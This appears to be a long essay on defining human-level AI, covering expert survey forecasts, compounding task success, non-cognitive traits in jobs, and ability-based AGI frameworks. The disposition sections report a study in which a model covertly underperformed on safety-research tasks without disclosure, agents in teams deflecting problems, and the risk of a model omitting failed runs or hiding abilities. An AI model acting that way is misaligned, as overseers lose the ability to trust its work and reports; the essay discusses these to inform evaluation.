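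One possible explanation for the 69-year gap is that the answers are sensitive to wording in general. Half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by given years. The first method put a 50 per cent chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. That 17-year difference is large for a trivial change in wording, but it is only a quarter of the gap.

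The year 2116 is also less reliable than it looks, because it depends on extrapolation. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years usually went no further than 50 years ahead, and the researchers extended each person's answers by fitting a curve to them. The dates for a 10 per cent chance need less extrapolation. They fall in the same order but are only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

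The preceding questions probably affected the answers too. People in the occupations group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined such a job will naturally give a late date for automating all jobs. People in the other group had considered four tasks from a list of 39 that included folding laundry and building a payment website.

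Respondents may also have understood a "task" as something narrow with a clear result, and an occupation as including unwritten responsibilities. This would fit the failures in the previous section, such as the agent that didn't warn Anna about her tax deadline. Or they may have thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical, although the list of tasks included wiring a house.

Some respondents may have answered about adoption, even though they were told to consider only what was feasible. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* when they write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment. Language models drafted most of their text, so it is weak evidence of how researchers read the question, but it suggests that the phrase is easy to misread this way.

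Finally, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain a 69-year gap only if many of the people who didn't get that instruction expected a catastrophe and allowed for it in their answers.

The preceding questions and the narrow reading of "task" seem the most likely causes, because they assume the least thought from respondents who were answering quickly. AI Impacts could test this by giving both groups the same preceding questions, or by asking the same people about tasks and occupations together. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* instead combines the two sets of answers into one forecast. This is reasonable if both questions describe the same event, but it produces a date that neither group gave.

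The researchers' judgments about which tasks are hard have also held up poorly. In the 2023 survey, they expected only one of the 39 tasks to be achieved later than HLMI: solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. While robots were still failing to fold towels, Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In a more recent survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happened at all. That is surprisingly late for a definition that leaves out physical work. These experts may be too cautious, since they expected METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success to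 reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and a model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030 for "HLMI", which there stands for human-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. Because this definition differs from the one behind the 2047 date, a reader who compared the two dates could easily conclude, wrongly, that opinion had changed.

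### Twenty tasks at 95 per cent

There is a real difference between doing tasks and doing jobs, whatever the respondents had in mind. Suppose a job consists of 20 necessary tasks and a machine succeeds at each of them 95 per cent of the time. If its failures are independent, its chance of completing the whole set unaided is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

To complete the set 95 per cent of the time, it would have to succeed at each task about 99.7 per cent of the time.

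*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic success rates for AI models on single tasks. It uses over 60,000 judgements by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from O*NET. On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and over 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the success rate for most text-based tasks will be between 88 and 97 per cent by 2030.

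| Success at each task | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 70% (late 2025) | 0.08% |
| 88% (low projection for 2030) | 8% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% (high projection for 2030) | 54% |

These rates are for work of minimally sufficient quality on tasks that a language model could attempt, so they favour the machine. Assuming that failures are independent could make the estimate for the full set of tasks too low or too high. A machine with a 95 per cent success rate would complete the full set 95 per cent of the time if all its failures happened on the same days, but would never complete it if exactly one task went wrong on each attempt at the set.

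A machine that can't do a job alone could still remove most of the work. If it succeeds at 95 per cent of tasks, a person who can easily spot the failures would need to redo only one task in 20 on average. Under a definition that requires a machine to do whole occupations, this job would not count as automated, though an employer might need far fewer people to do it.

However, the calculation doesn't explain the survey gap, because HLMI requires machines to be better than people, and people's errors compound too. A worker who succeeds at each task 94 per cent of the time would complete all 20 only 29 per cent of the time, less often than the machine. The worker would do better than the machine only by being better at something the list leaves out, such as noticing mistakes. If the worker caught and fixed half of their mistakes, their success rate per task would rise to 97 per cent and their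 chance of completing all 20 to 54 per cent. A machine could therefore beat people at each listed task and still be worse at the job.

The public also seems to think that a whole job is harder to automate than a single impressive achievement. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 per cent of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5 per cent of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own current work by then. Over half of the staff at Anthropic, which ran the survey, expect this of their own work. The public's two answers are consistent, since one discovery in one field would be enough for the first. But people may also overestimate how hard their own jobs are to automate because they know all the awkward parts.

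### Why use jobs at all?

The main advantage of a job-based definition is that outsiders can check whether a machine meets it. Anybody can understand the claim that a machine can do a paralegal's work, and law firms would soon find out if it was false. Whether the claim is true also matters to workers, because it affects their wages and whether anyone needs to hire them.

Jobs are also harder to fake than most tests. A model may have memorised the answers to a published exam, but not next month's accounts for a particular firm. A long list of jobs also protects against shortcuts, because engineers can find a shortcut for one job much more easily than for 1,500. MIRI points out that a scientist in the 1960s might have taken a driverless car as proof of AGI, but Google built one partly by mapping the roads very precisely in advance.

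MIRI suggests making the test practical by giving machines a vocational exam for each job, such as the written and driving tests for a commercial licence. This would be cheaper than employing the machine, but much less reliable. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, warns in a chapter for the OECD that exams designed to distinguish between people can mislead when machines take them. An exam for people can leave out anything that every candidate can do. For example, no bar exam checks whether a lawyer will still remember a client a month later, but an employer would need to check whether a language model could.

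### Tractors, buggy whips and cheap haircuts

Two centuries ago most people worked on the land, and machines now do most of what they did. Judged by the work that existed then, tractors and combine harvesters might already "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as OpenAI's charter puts it, yet nobody would call them human-level AI. The charter also requires systems to be "highly autonomous", but a collection of self-driving farm machines might meet that condition too. Nilsson's requirement of a single teachable system is better, because a combine harvester can't learn other jobs, such as washing dishes.

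The list of jobs also changes in response to machines. Suppose people do 100 jobs and machines become able to do 60 of them. Employers automate those 60, and people move into 20 new jobs that machines can't do. People now do 60 jobs, the 40 that were left and the 20 new ones, and machines can do none of them. The score on Nilsson's test has fallen from 60 per cent to zero, although the machines are as good as before. Epoch AI had the same problem on a small scale when it dropped the chart task that models had learned to do.

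Fixing the list at a particular date prevents this. The Forecasting Research Institute partly takes this approach by comparing machines with human performance in 2025. But a fixed list gradually goes out of date. Nilsson's example of a vanished trade was making buggy whips, and a machine's skill at that would interest few people now.

Machines can also take over jobs without doing them as well as people. AI Impacts imagines AI replacing every hairdresser, with slightly worse haircuts at a much lower price. If this doesn't count as human-level, machines could take all human work without ever meeting the definition. If it does count, it is hard to say how bad the haircuts could get before it stopped counting. The definition can't be whatever buyers prefer either, because they already prefer many simple machines to human labour. HLMI avoids the problem by requiring machines to be both better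 and cheaper than people, so it is a clear standard of ability but a poor predictor of when people will lose their jobs.

Under definitions that require a machine to do every task, a machine would also qualify as human-level very late. Skills develop unevenly, so by the time a machine matched people at their best remaining skill, it would be far better than them at most others. AI Impacts warns that the effects people expect from human-level AI could therefore arrive before any machine technically qualifies. Some of those effects may require automating only one occupation. For example, machines that could do all the work of an AI researcher could speed up the development of their successors, even if no robot could yet work as a roofer's helper.

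## Must a job-based definition include non-cognitive traits?

Two bookkeepers may be equally good at balancing accounts, but if one often misses work and hides mistakes, employers will want the other. A job-based definition must therefore specify whether a machine needs the other qualities employers want, as well as knowledge and skill. Economists call these qualities "non-cognitive" traits. The term covers requirements as different as finishing dull work and being human, and machines meet some far better than others.

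### What economists mean by "non-cognitive"

Americans who drop out of high school can take an exam, the GED, to earn a certificate officially equivalent to a diploma. In 2001 James Heckman and Yona Rubinstein tried to explain why the certificate didn't raise its holders' earnings. Lundberg (2018), in *Noncognitive Skills as Human Capital*, credits this study and a later one by Heckman with making the term "noncognitive skills" prominent in economics. The certificate holders had passed the exam but were more likely than ordinary graduates to use drugs and commit minor crimes, so Heckman and Rubinstein inferred that they lacked something besides knowledge. They may have lacked whatever makes graduates less likely to quit or miss work. In a 1988 study, Andrew Weiss found that graduates' lower rates of quitting and absence could explain nearly all of the link between finishing high school and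 earning more.

Researchers have since applied the term to almost anything that predicts success and isn't a test score. Lundberg's examples include parents' descriptions of a toddler's temperament, records of school suspensions, and how much people fidgeted while answering a survey.

Psychologists dislike the term "non-cognitive" because these traits involve thinking. Someone who keeps checking invoices on a Friday afternoon has to direct their attention and resist distractions, skills that also help with mathematics. Borghans, Duckworth, Heckman and ter Weel (2008) gave up the word for this reason in *The Economics and Psychology of Personality Traits*, although Heckman had used it himself. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Name That Baby* (2015) calls the label "vacuous and wrong at the same time". Motivation and anxiety, in turn, affect people's scores on intelligence tests.

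Borghans and colleagues still think it is possible to separate ability from personality, by looking at what each task demands. They treat a person's performance on a task as a sum. With only two traits, it would be

performance = average + a × ability + b × persistence + everything else.

The multipliers a and b depend on the task and are the same for everyone who attempts it. The multiplier b may be close to zero for a two-minute logic puzzle but is probably large for checking 400 invoices. Whether a job requires persistence therefore depends on the size of b, not on whether persistence counts as a kind of thinking.

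### Four requirements under one name

When people say that a job needs non-cognitive traits, they might have any of four different requirements in mind. A hospice nurse meets all four. She checks a patient's medicine pump at four in the morning, though nobody would know if she skipped it. She notices that the patient's daughter hasn't understood the doctor, and explains again without embarrassing her. She is sad when the patient dies. She is also a person, who will one day die herself.

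- **Dispositions** are tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as honesty, persistence and care over details.
- **Social skill** is the ability to get good results with other people.
- **Felt emotion** means actually having the feelings that a kind act suggests.
- **Human status** means being a person, regardless of how one behaves.

An employer can check dispositions and social skill by watching a worker for long enough. Nobody can directly check whether a person or a machine feels emotion. It is easy to check whether a worker is human, but a machine can't become human by improving its abilities.

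### What employers pay for

The case for including these traits is that employers pay for them. In 2006 Heckman, Jora Stixrud and Sergio Urzua used a survey that had followed thousands of Americans since 1979, when they were 14 to 22. They measured cognitive skill by aptitude tests, and non-cognitive skill by young people's self-esteem and sense of control over their own lives. For many outcomes at work and outside it, going from the lowest to the highest level of non-cognitive skill made at least as much difference as the same change in cognitive skill.

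In the Perry Preschool experiment, disadvantaged small children with low IQs received extra support, and researchers followed them and a comparison group into their forties. By age ten the two groups had the same average IQ, yet the supported group went on to be far more successful. Borghans and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in personality and motivation.

In *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017), David Deming found that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American labour force between 1980 and 2012, while jobs requiring much mathematics but little interaction shrank by 3.3 points. He also compared two generations of young workers and found that social skills improved employment and wages much more in the 2000s than in the 1980s and 1990s. He argues that social skills make teamwork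 more efficient, because people who get on well can more easily divide the work according to who does what best.

These findings may not apply to every kind of job. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) studied the same two generations and found that the growing reward for social skills went largely to college-educated workers. Lundberg's own analysis of two surveys found that every measure of non-cognitive skill had only a weak effect on earnings among people with the same education. These traits may mainly help people get through school, in which case they matter less for a machine, which doesn't need educational credentials.

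Studies of job performance avoid this problem because they measure how well people do after they are hired. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the average correlation between various measures and performance. The last column of the table converts each correlation into the chance that someone who scores above the median on the measure will also perform above the median, assuming both follow a bell curve. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent.

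| Measure | Correlation with performance | Chance of above-median performance |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 60% |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31, later revised to 0.23 | 60%, later 57% |
| Conscientiousness at work | 0.25 | 58% |
| Emotional intelligence, tested as an ability | 0.22 | 57% |
| Conscientiousness in general | 0.21 | 57% |
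| Agreeableness in general | 0.10 | 53% |

Psychologists had long put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51, which made personality look unimportant by comparison. Sackett and colleagues argue that this figure came from a statistical correction that researchers had misapplied. On the newest estimate, a few questions about how careful somebody is at work predict performance about as well as an intelligence test.

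Conscientiousness alone is a weak predictor of job performance. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2021), which combines 54 earlier reviews covering more than half a million people, puts the correlation at 0.19. In *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, Kepes and McDaniel (2015) found that published studies exaggerate it by around 30 per cent, mainly because small effects are missing from the journals. Personality also matters more in some jobs than in others, according to Michael Wilmot and Deniz Ones in the University of Arkansas' *Personality Traits Predict Performance Differently Across Different Jobs*.

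Researchers disagree about whether personality matters more than intelligence in life as a whole. According to *Intelligence, Personality, and the Prediction of Life Outcomes*, Borghans and co-authors used four datasets to argue that it generally does. Zisman and Ganzach reanalysed two of the four, added four more, and concluded that intelligence was the better predictor of school grades and income. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests and outcomes each side used.

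These correlations measure how far differences between workers explain differences in performance, so they are a poor guide to what a definition of human-level AI should include. A trait that every worker has can't explain any difference between them. If none of a bank's hundred cashiers ever steals, honesty has no correlation with performance there, even though the bank couldn't do without it. Machines may lack dispositions that employers take for granted in nearly everyone they hire, so a low correlation among people doesn't show that a machine can do the job without the trait.

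### Dispositions in machines

In *A multidisciplinary task-based perspective for evaluating the impact of AI autonomy*, Fernández-Macías, Gómez and colleagues (2018) complained that recent studies, including Frey and Osborne's, had largely ignored personality and the way groups work together. This is a little unfair to Frey and Osborne, who counted social intelligence among their three bottlenecks to automation. But none of their nine ratings measured whether a worker is careful or honest.

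Two findings from November 2026 suggest that a job-based definition should include non-cognitive traits. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, but about 16 per cent in matching tasks presented as research on making AI more capable. The model didn't disclose that its safety work was worse. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents working in teams checked less than agents working alone, and more often ignored or deflected problems.

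Lack of ability is a poor explanation for either result, because the models did better on similar work in a different setting. To look for other dispositions in the same way, researchers can keep the task fixed, change something that shouldn't matter, such as the task's stated purpose or whether anyone seems to be watching, and see whether the work gets worse.

Machines' dispositions also differ from people's in ways that matter to an employer. If one clerk is careless, a firm can give the important work to somebody else, but if the firm runs a thousand copies of a careless model, every copy has the same fault. However, a developer can retrain a model in weeks, whereas Borghans and colleagues find that people become more conscientious gradually over a lifetime.

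### The juror and the waiter

The case for excluding non-cognitive traits is mostly about human status. When AI Impacts asked researchers about high-level machine intelligence, it told them to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", and gave the example of being accepted as a jury member. This instruction excludes only aspects of tasks, so jury service is still something a machine must be able to do. It must follow the evidence and weigh the witnesses' accounts at least as well as a person, and respondents should ignore only the fact that no court would seat it.

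Without such a clause, whether a machine was human-level would depend partly on the law. A parliament could bring human-level AI closer by allowing machines to serve on juries, or push it further away by reserving another profession for people, even if the machines' abilities stayed the same.

The waiter is a different case, because the obstacle is customers' taste. AI Impacts argues that if machines can't fully compete for the job merely because a small group of diners prefers human waiters, this "will not make a large difference to anything". A definition that requires machines to replace people in every economically useful skill is therefore too strict. If 5 diners in 100 insisted on a human waiter, machines could serve the other 95 and nearly all the expected effects of automation would follow, yet waiting tables would never count as automated under the strict definition.

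The argument depends on the group being small. The journalist Timothy Lee has written that the chance to interact with other people is a big selling point for fancy restaurants, farmers' markets and fitness classes. If most of their customers value that interaction, the exception covers much of their business.

A 2017 reply from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, proposes an "Emotional Turing Test", which AI passes as human-level when dealing with it makes people feel just as they would after dealing with a random human. The reply points out that human waiters vary in charm, whereas every machine could run the most charming software available.

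This treats being human as a matter of social skill, which would work if customers cared only about how the waiter behaved. But in the experiments on empathy described earlier, people valued the same words less when they thought a machine had written them, so a waiter that was open about being a machine might fail the test however charming it was.

### What people pay for a human

*Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9 per cent of survey respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person than for work made by AI. But people can say this without paying anything, and they may give the answer that makes them look generous to artists.

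*Creative destruction* (2026) measured what buyers would pay in an experimental market where people and AI both designed games. When buyers didn't know who had made a game, they would pay 6.8 cents more on average for the AI's games. When the researchers made it very clear that no human had been involved, buyers would still pay 6.0 cents more. The researchers concluded that buyers had no intrinsic preference for human-made products.

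That conclusion is slightly too strong. The advantage fell by 0.8 cents, but the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents either way, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for human work. It still shows that any such preference was too weak to outweigh the difference in quality between the games. Games are also a favourable case for machines, because the buyer never meets the designer.

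The evidence from services is more mixed. *Human or Robot?* (2025), a study of parcel delivery, reviews earlier research on when customers want a person to serve them. In that research, customers regard robots as less empathetic in emotional situations and are more willing to be served by people when buying healthy food. Some customers also seem to like feeling superior to whoever serves them, a feeling a robot can't give them. But Holthöwer and Van Doorn found in 2023 that customers preferred a robot for embarrassing purchases, such as medicine for a sexually transmitted disease, because they felt less judged.

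Some diners prefer a human server for the company, but some patients prefer a machine for the privacy. Being human is therefore sometimes a disadvantage, which complicates the case for including it in the definition. A definition that credited people for the first preference would also have to credit machines for the second. It would then measure what customers in a particular country currently prefer more than what machines can do.

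None of this evidence covers the jobs where it probably matters most that the worker is human, such as a priest hearing confession or a carer at a deathbed. We can't tell from the market for games how many people would accept a machine in those roles, even at a much lower price.

### Four jobs under three definitions

The choice of traits matters more for some jobs than for others. The table below gives rough verdicts on the best current models in four roles, under definitions that include none, two or all of the four requirements. Each requirement counts only where the job calls for it. The verdicts are for models with a hypothetical body as capable as a person's, because robots' clumsiness would otherwise make them fail as nurses and waiters under every definition.

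| Role | None of the four | With dispositions and social skill | With all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | Yes, for much of the work | Not yet | Not yet |
| Hospice nurse | Probably | Unproven | No |
| Waiter | Yes | Probably | Not for diners who want a person |
| Juror | Probably | Doubtful | No |

A definition based on the engineer's job must include dispositions. Models can do many programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a day, but an employer also needs to know that an AI engineer won't quietly do worse work on a project it has doubts about, or leave failed runs out of a report. The definition doesn't need to include felt emotion or human status, because nobody chooses an engineer for either.

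Whether a model could do a juror's job depends on which traits the definition counts. Models can follow long documents and argue well, so they could probably weigh written evidence as well as an ordinary citizen, though judging a nervous witness would be harder. A juror must also be willing to hold out against eleven others who are wrong. The finding that agents in teams check less and deflect problems is a reason to doubt that models would do this, and twelve copies of one model might all make the same mistake. If the definition also counts human status, the law excludes a machine however well it performs.

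A waiter's conversations are short and mostly predictable, so social skill is a small obstacle to automating the job, although the spoken systems tested so far have had poor timing. Being served by a human matters only to some diners.

The nurse is the hardest case. Models score well on written tests about emotion, but nobody has shown that a model can care for dying people and their families for months, which also requires noticing what they leave unsaid. If the definition includes all four requirements, a machine fails because it isn't human. If the definition adds felt emotion but leaves out human status, the verdict is unknown, because nobody can tell whether models feel anything.

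Machines fail as nurses and waiters in every column unless we imagine them with bodies. In late 2026, whether to include non-cognitive traits therefore matters most for work done at a desk or by talking.

### Which of the four belong in the definition?

The most defensible job-based definition includes dispositions and social skill but not human status, though it may not need to name the first two. A machine that does a nurse's or an engineer's work acceptably for a year, with no more supervision than a person gets, must have whatever dispositions the work requires. Research on hiring supports this approach. Sackett and colleagues found that measures based on the particular job, such as work samples and structured interviews, generally predict performance better than tests of general traits. A long, realistic trial is the equivalent of a work sample for a machine. A one-hour test with a clear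 brief would not measure dispositions, even if the definition included them.

People who would leave dispositions out can reply that an unwilling worker may still be able. A brilliant engineer who sabotages a project hasn't become less intelligent. This matters most for safety, because a machine that could do every job but hid it would fail the definition just when its abilities mattered most. That is a good reason to measure separately what a machine can do when it tries, but a weaker reason to change a job-based definition, because an employer can't replace anyone with a machine that won't do good work.

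People who would include human status also have a good argument, because workers want to know when machines will be able to replace them. If millions of customers insist on human teachers and carers, a definition that ignores this will give too early a date. Chess players still earn a living from the game almost thirty years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, because spectators want to watch people play. But this demand can change while machines stay the same, so it belongs in a forecast of employment rather than in a statement about what machines can do. Such a statement should still mention the jobs where customers or the law insist on a person.

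Whether to include felt emotion is harder to decide. The argument for including it is that a dying patient may want somebody to care, so a machine that only behaved as if it cared would fail at the central part of the job, however well it did everything else. The argument against is that employers have never hired on this basis. A hospice can dismiss a nurse for neglecting patients or speaking coldly to them, but it cannot tell what a kind and careful nurse feels, and it keeps employing her even if she feels nothing. Requiring felt emotion would also remove the main advantage of a job-based definition, which is that outsiders can check whether a machine meets it.

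Much of what people want from felt emotion can be counted as conduct or demand. If concern makes a nurse stay past the end of her shift, that shows in her conduct, and a machine can be held to the same standard. If patients are comforted only because they believe the nurse feels something, their preference is like a diner's preference for a human waiter and belongs in a forecast of demand. Someone who thinks being cared about is good in itself can still accept that a machine does the nurse's job.

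## Should human-level AI be defined by mental abilities instead?

An ability-based definition rates a machine on its memory, reasoning, vision and other mental abilities instead of the jobs it can do. This avoids some of the problems with a job-based definition. The trade of making buggy whips has almost vanished, but people still need to remember names, and changes in the law or in diners' tastes don't affect how well a machine can do that. Psychologists have also tested such abilities in people for over a century. But it is hard to decide which abilities to include, how much each should count, and whether a test designed for people measures the same thing in a machine.

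### Ten domains and a score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed scoring scheme. The paper defines AGI as a machine whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a "well-educated adult".

To make this measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of scores that rise and fall together, a method called factor analysis. For example, if people who are good at remembering stories also tend to be good at remembering pairs of words, both tests probably draw on a broader ability to store memories. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad domains from the theory and made each worth 10 points.

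| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
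| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage was GPT-5's largest gap, accounting for 10 of its 43 missing points. Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. Retrieval, for example, includes 4 points for not making things up, and neither model earned any of them.

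These scores are out of date, but in August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only these two models. A current model would probably do better at on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 lost points there on finding hidden rules, and GPT-6 Astra has worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. Vision has probably improved less. Its sample tasks include mazes and mental rotation, and models did badly at both in 2026 tests.

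The score for memory storage depends on whether saved notes count. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "contortion" when a model uses a very long input to make up for having no lasting memory, and suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights instead. But their sample tasks specify only a result, such as summarising the end of a novel draft from the day before, which an agent could do by saving the draft in a file. A model with fixed weights can't score above 90 if notes don't count, but current agents could already earn some of the missing points if they do. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to grade systems themselves and reach different totals, and two careful graders could differ by as much as 10 points on memory storage alone.

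### Two machines that both score 80

A total can also hide large differences between machines.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory storage | 8 | 0 |
| Visual processing | 8 | 0 |
| Each of the other eight domains | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | **80** | **80** |

A law firm would not treat these two systems as interchangeable. System A would make occasional mistakes in everything. System B would write better arguments, but it wouldn't remember a client from one day to the next and couldn't read a site plan. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn about a system that scores 90 but has no long-term memory storage, and they recommend publishing the full profile of scores with the total.

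They also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. If that is right, adding up the points is the wrong calculation. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. System A would still get 8 out of 10, but System B would get zero. A drawback is that a machine with 10 points in nine domains and 1 in the last would get 7.9, but would drop to zero if it lost that single point. Any formula involves a judgement about how far one ability can make up for another, which is a good reason to prefer the profile.

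### Google DeepMind's two frameworks

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) rated systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A general system was "competent" if it matched at least the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and "expert" if it reached the 90th percentile. The paper classed ChatGPT as "emerging" AGI, a lower level for systems about as good as an unskilled person. It didn't supply tests for deciding which level a system had reached.

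Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) try to fill that gap for DeepMind in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. They divide intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Metacognition means knowing the limits of one's knowledge and noticing one's errors. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give it a separate domain, though it would cover one of the clearest weaknesses of current models, their poor judgement of their own work.

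To test a machine, researchers first give it a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, which an independent body has checked. They then give people the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. These people should be a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, roughly equivalent to American high school. Finally, the researchers work out what percentage of the sample the machine outperforms on each faculty.

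Percentiles show how an AI compares with people, which ordinary test scores do not. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. Nobody can tell from the second score whether most people would do better or worse, so it may not be a weakness.

But the standard is stricter than it may sound. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but the people in that half differ from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median on all ten. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, which raises the share. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed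 a bell curve, it would be one in 11. A machine could therefore fall below the median on at least one faculty and still have a better overall profile than most people.

No real system has a DeepMind profile yet. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the profiles with hypothetical systems. They say good tests are especially scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Social, emotional and physical abilities

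The two detailed schemes differ most on the abilities that people least associate with intelligence tests.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Social skill | In, but scattered over several domains | In, as a faculty that includes cooperation, negotiation and persuasion |
| Recognising emotion | In, through faces and knowledge of people | In |
| Expressing emotion | Only through a natural-sounding voice | In, as part of speech |
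| Feeling emotion | Out | Out |
| Controlling a body | Out | In, as part of generation |
| Touch | Out | Mentioned as useful, but not worked out |
| Speed | In, with 10 points | Measured separately, because it depends partly on hardware |
| Dispositions | Out | Measured separately |

Burnell and colleagues use "propensities" to mean dispositions, such as how willing a system is to take risks. An ability-based definition, unlike a job-based one, can leave these out without contradiction because it describes only what a machine can do.

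Including movement but not touch is harder to defend, because handling cloth or a key requires both. The framework also doesn't specify whether a system with no body fails the movement part or skips it.

Both schemes include social skill, but a short test can miss it. In a sample question, Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a shopper knows her crisps are mouldy, but not what she will do next. A machine could therefore earn points for understanding other minds without being able to use that understanding.

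### Objections to using human tests

Ernest Davis warns that professional exams leave out whatever every candidate can do. His warning applies even more strongly to intelligence tests, because factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between people. If every adult could remember this morning's conversation equally well, factor analysis would not detect that ability, although a machine might lack it completely.

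Both schemes partly address this. Hendrycks and colleagues include many things that nearly everyone can do, such as recalling a shopping list, and GPT-5 got its worst result on these. Burnell and colleagues ask for tasks that people find easy as well as tasks they find hard. But somebody has to think of each task, and people tend not to notice what they do without effort. Neither scheme can rule out that an AI lacks some ability that no psychologist had a reason to test.

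*The Relativity of AGI* (January 2026) objects that "human" is not a single standard. The frameworks use three different ones. *Levels of AGI* compares machines with people skilled at the task, Burnell and colleagues with a broad sample of adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult. The last standard is higher than "well-educated adult" suggests, because a score of 100 requires mastery of every domain, and many graduates have forgotten subjects such as calculus. The best reply is to state the comparison group every time, as a doctor does when saying that a child is tall for a six-year-old. This makes claims checkable but gives up the idea that machines become "human-level" at a single moment.

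Another objection concerns the general factor, often called g. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number summarises a person fairly well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (April 2026) questions whether one factor can describe machines. There is evidence on both sides, partly because "describe" can mean ranking models against one another or comparing them with people. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research finding that many abilities of AI systems rise together with the computation used to train them, so a single number may rank models against one another. But it can't place a model relative to people if the model has full marks in mathematics and none for memory.

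Even rankings of models now depend on the subject. According to Lee, Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index, but Fable leads on software.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further and argues that machine intelligence is strange, rather than higher or lower than ours. GPT-5.5, for example, could multiply four-digit numbers instantly but couldn't follow a tangled rope in a picture. Burnell and colleagues concede part of this, noting that machines take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and that some can sense distances with lasers. A profile of ten human abilities leaves out abilities that people lack.

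This is a strong argument against a single scale of intelligence, but a weaker one against comparing machines with people at all. A hospital deciding whether to give a nurse's task to a machine needs to know where the machine falls short of a nurse, however strange its other abilities are.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". In an interview quoted by the AGI Society, he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified as AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

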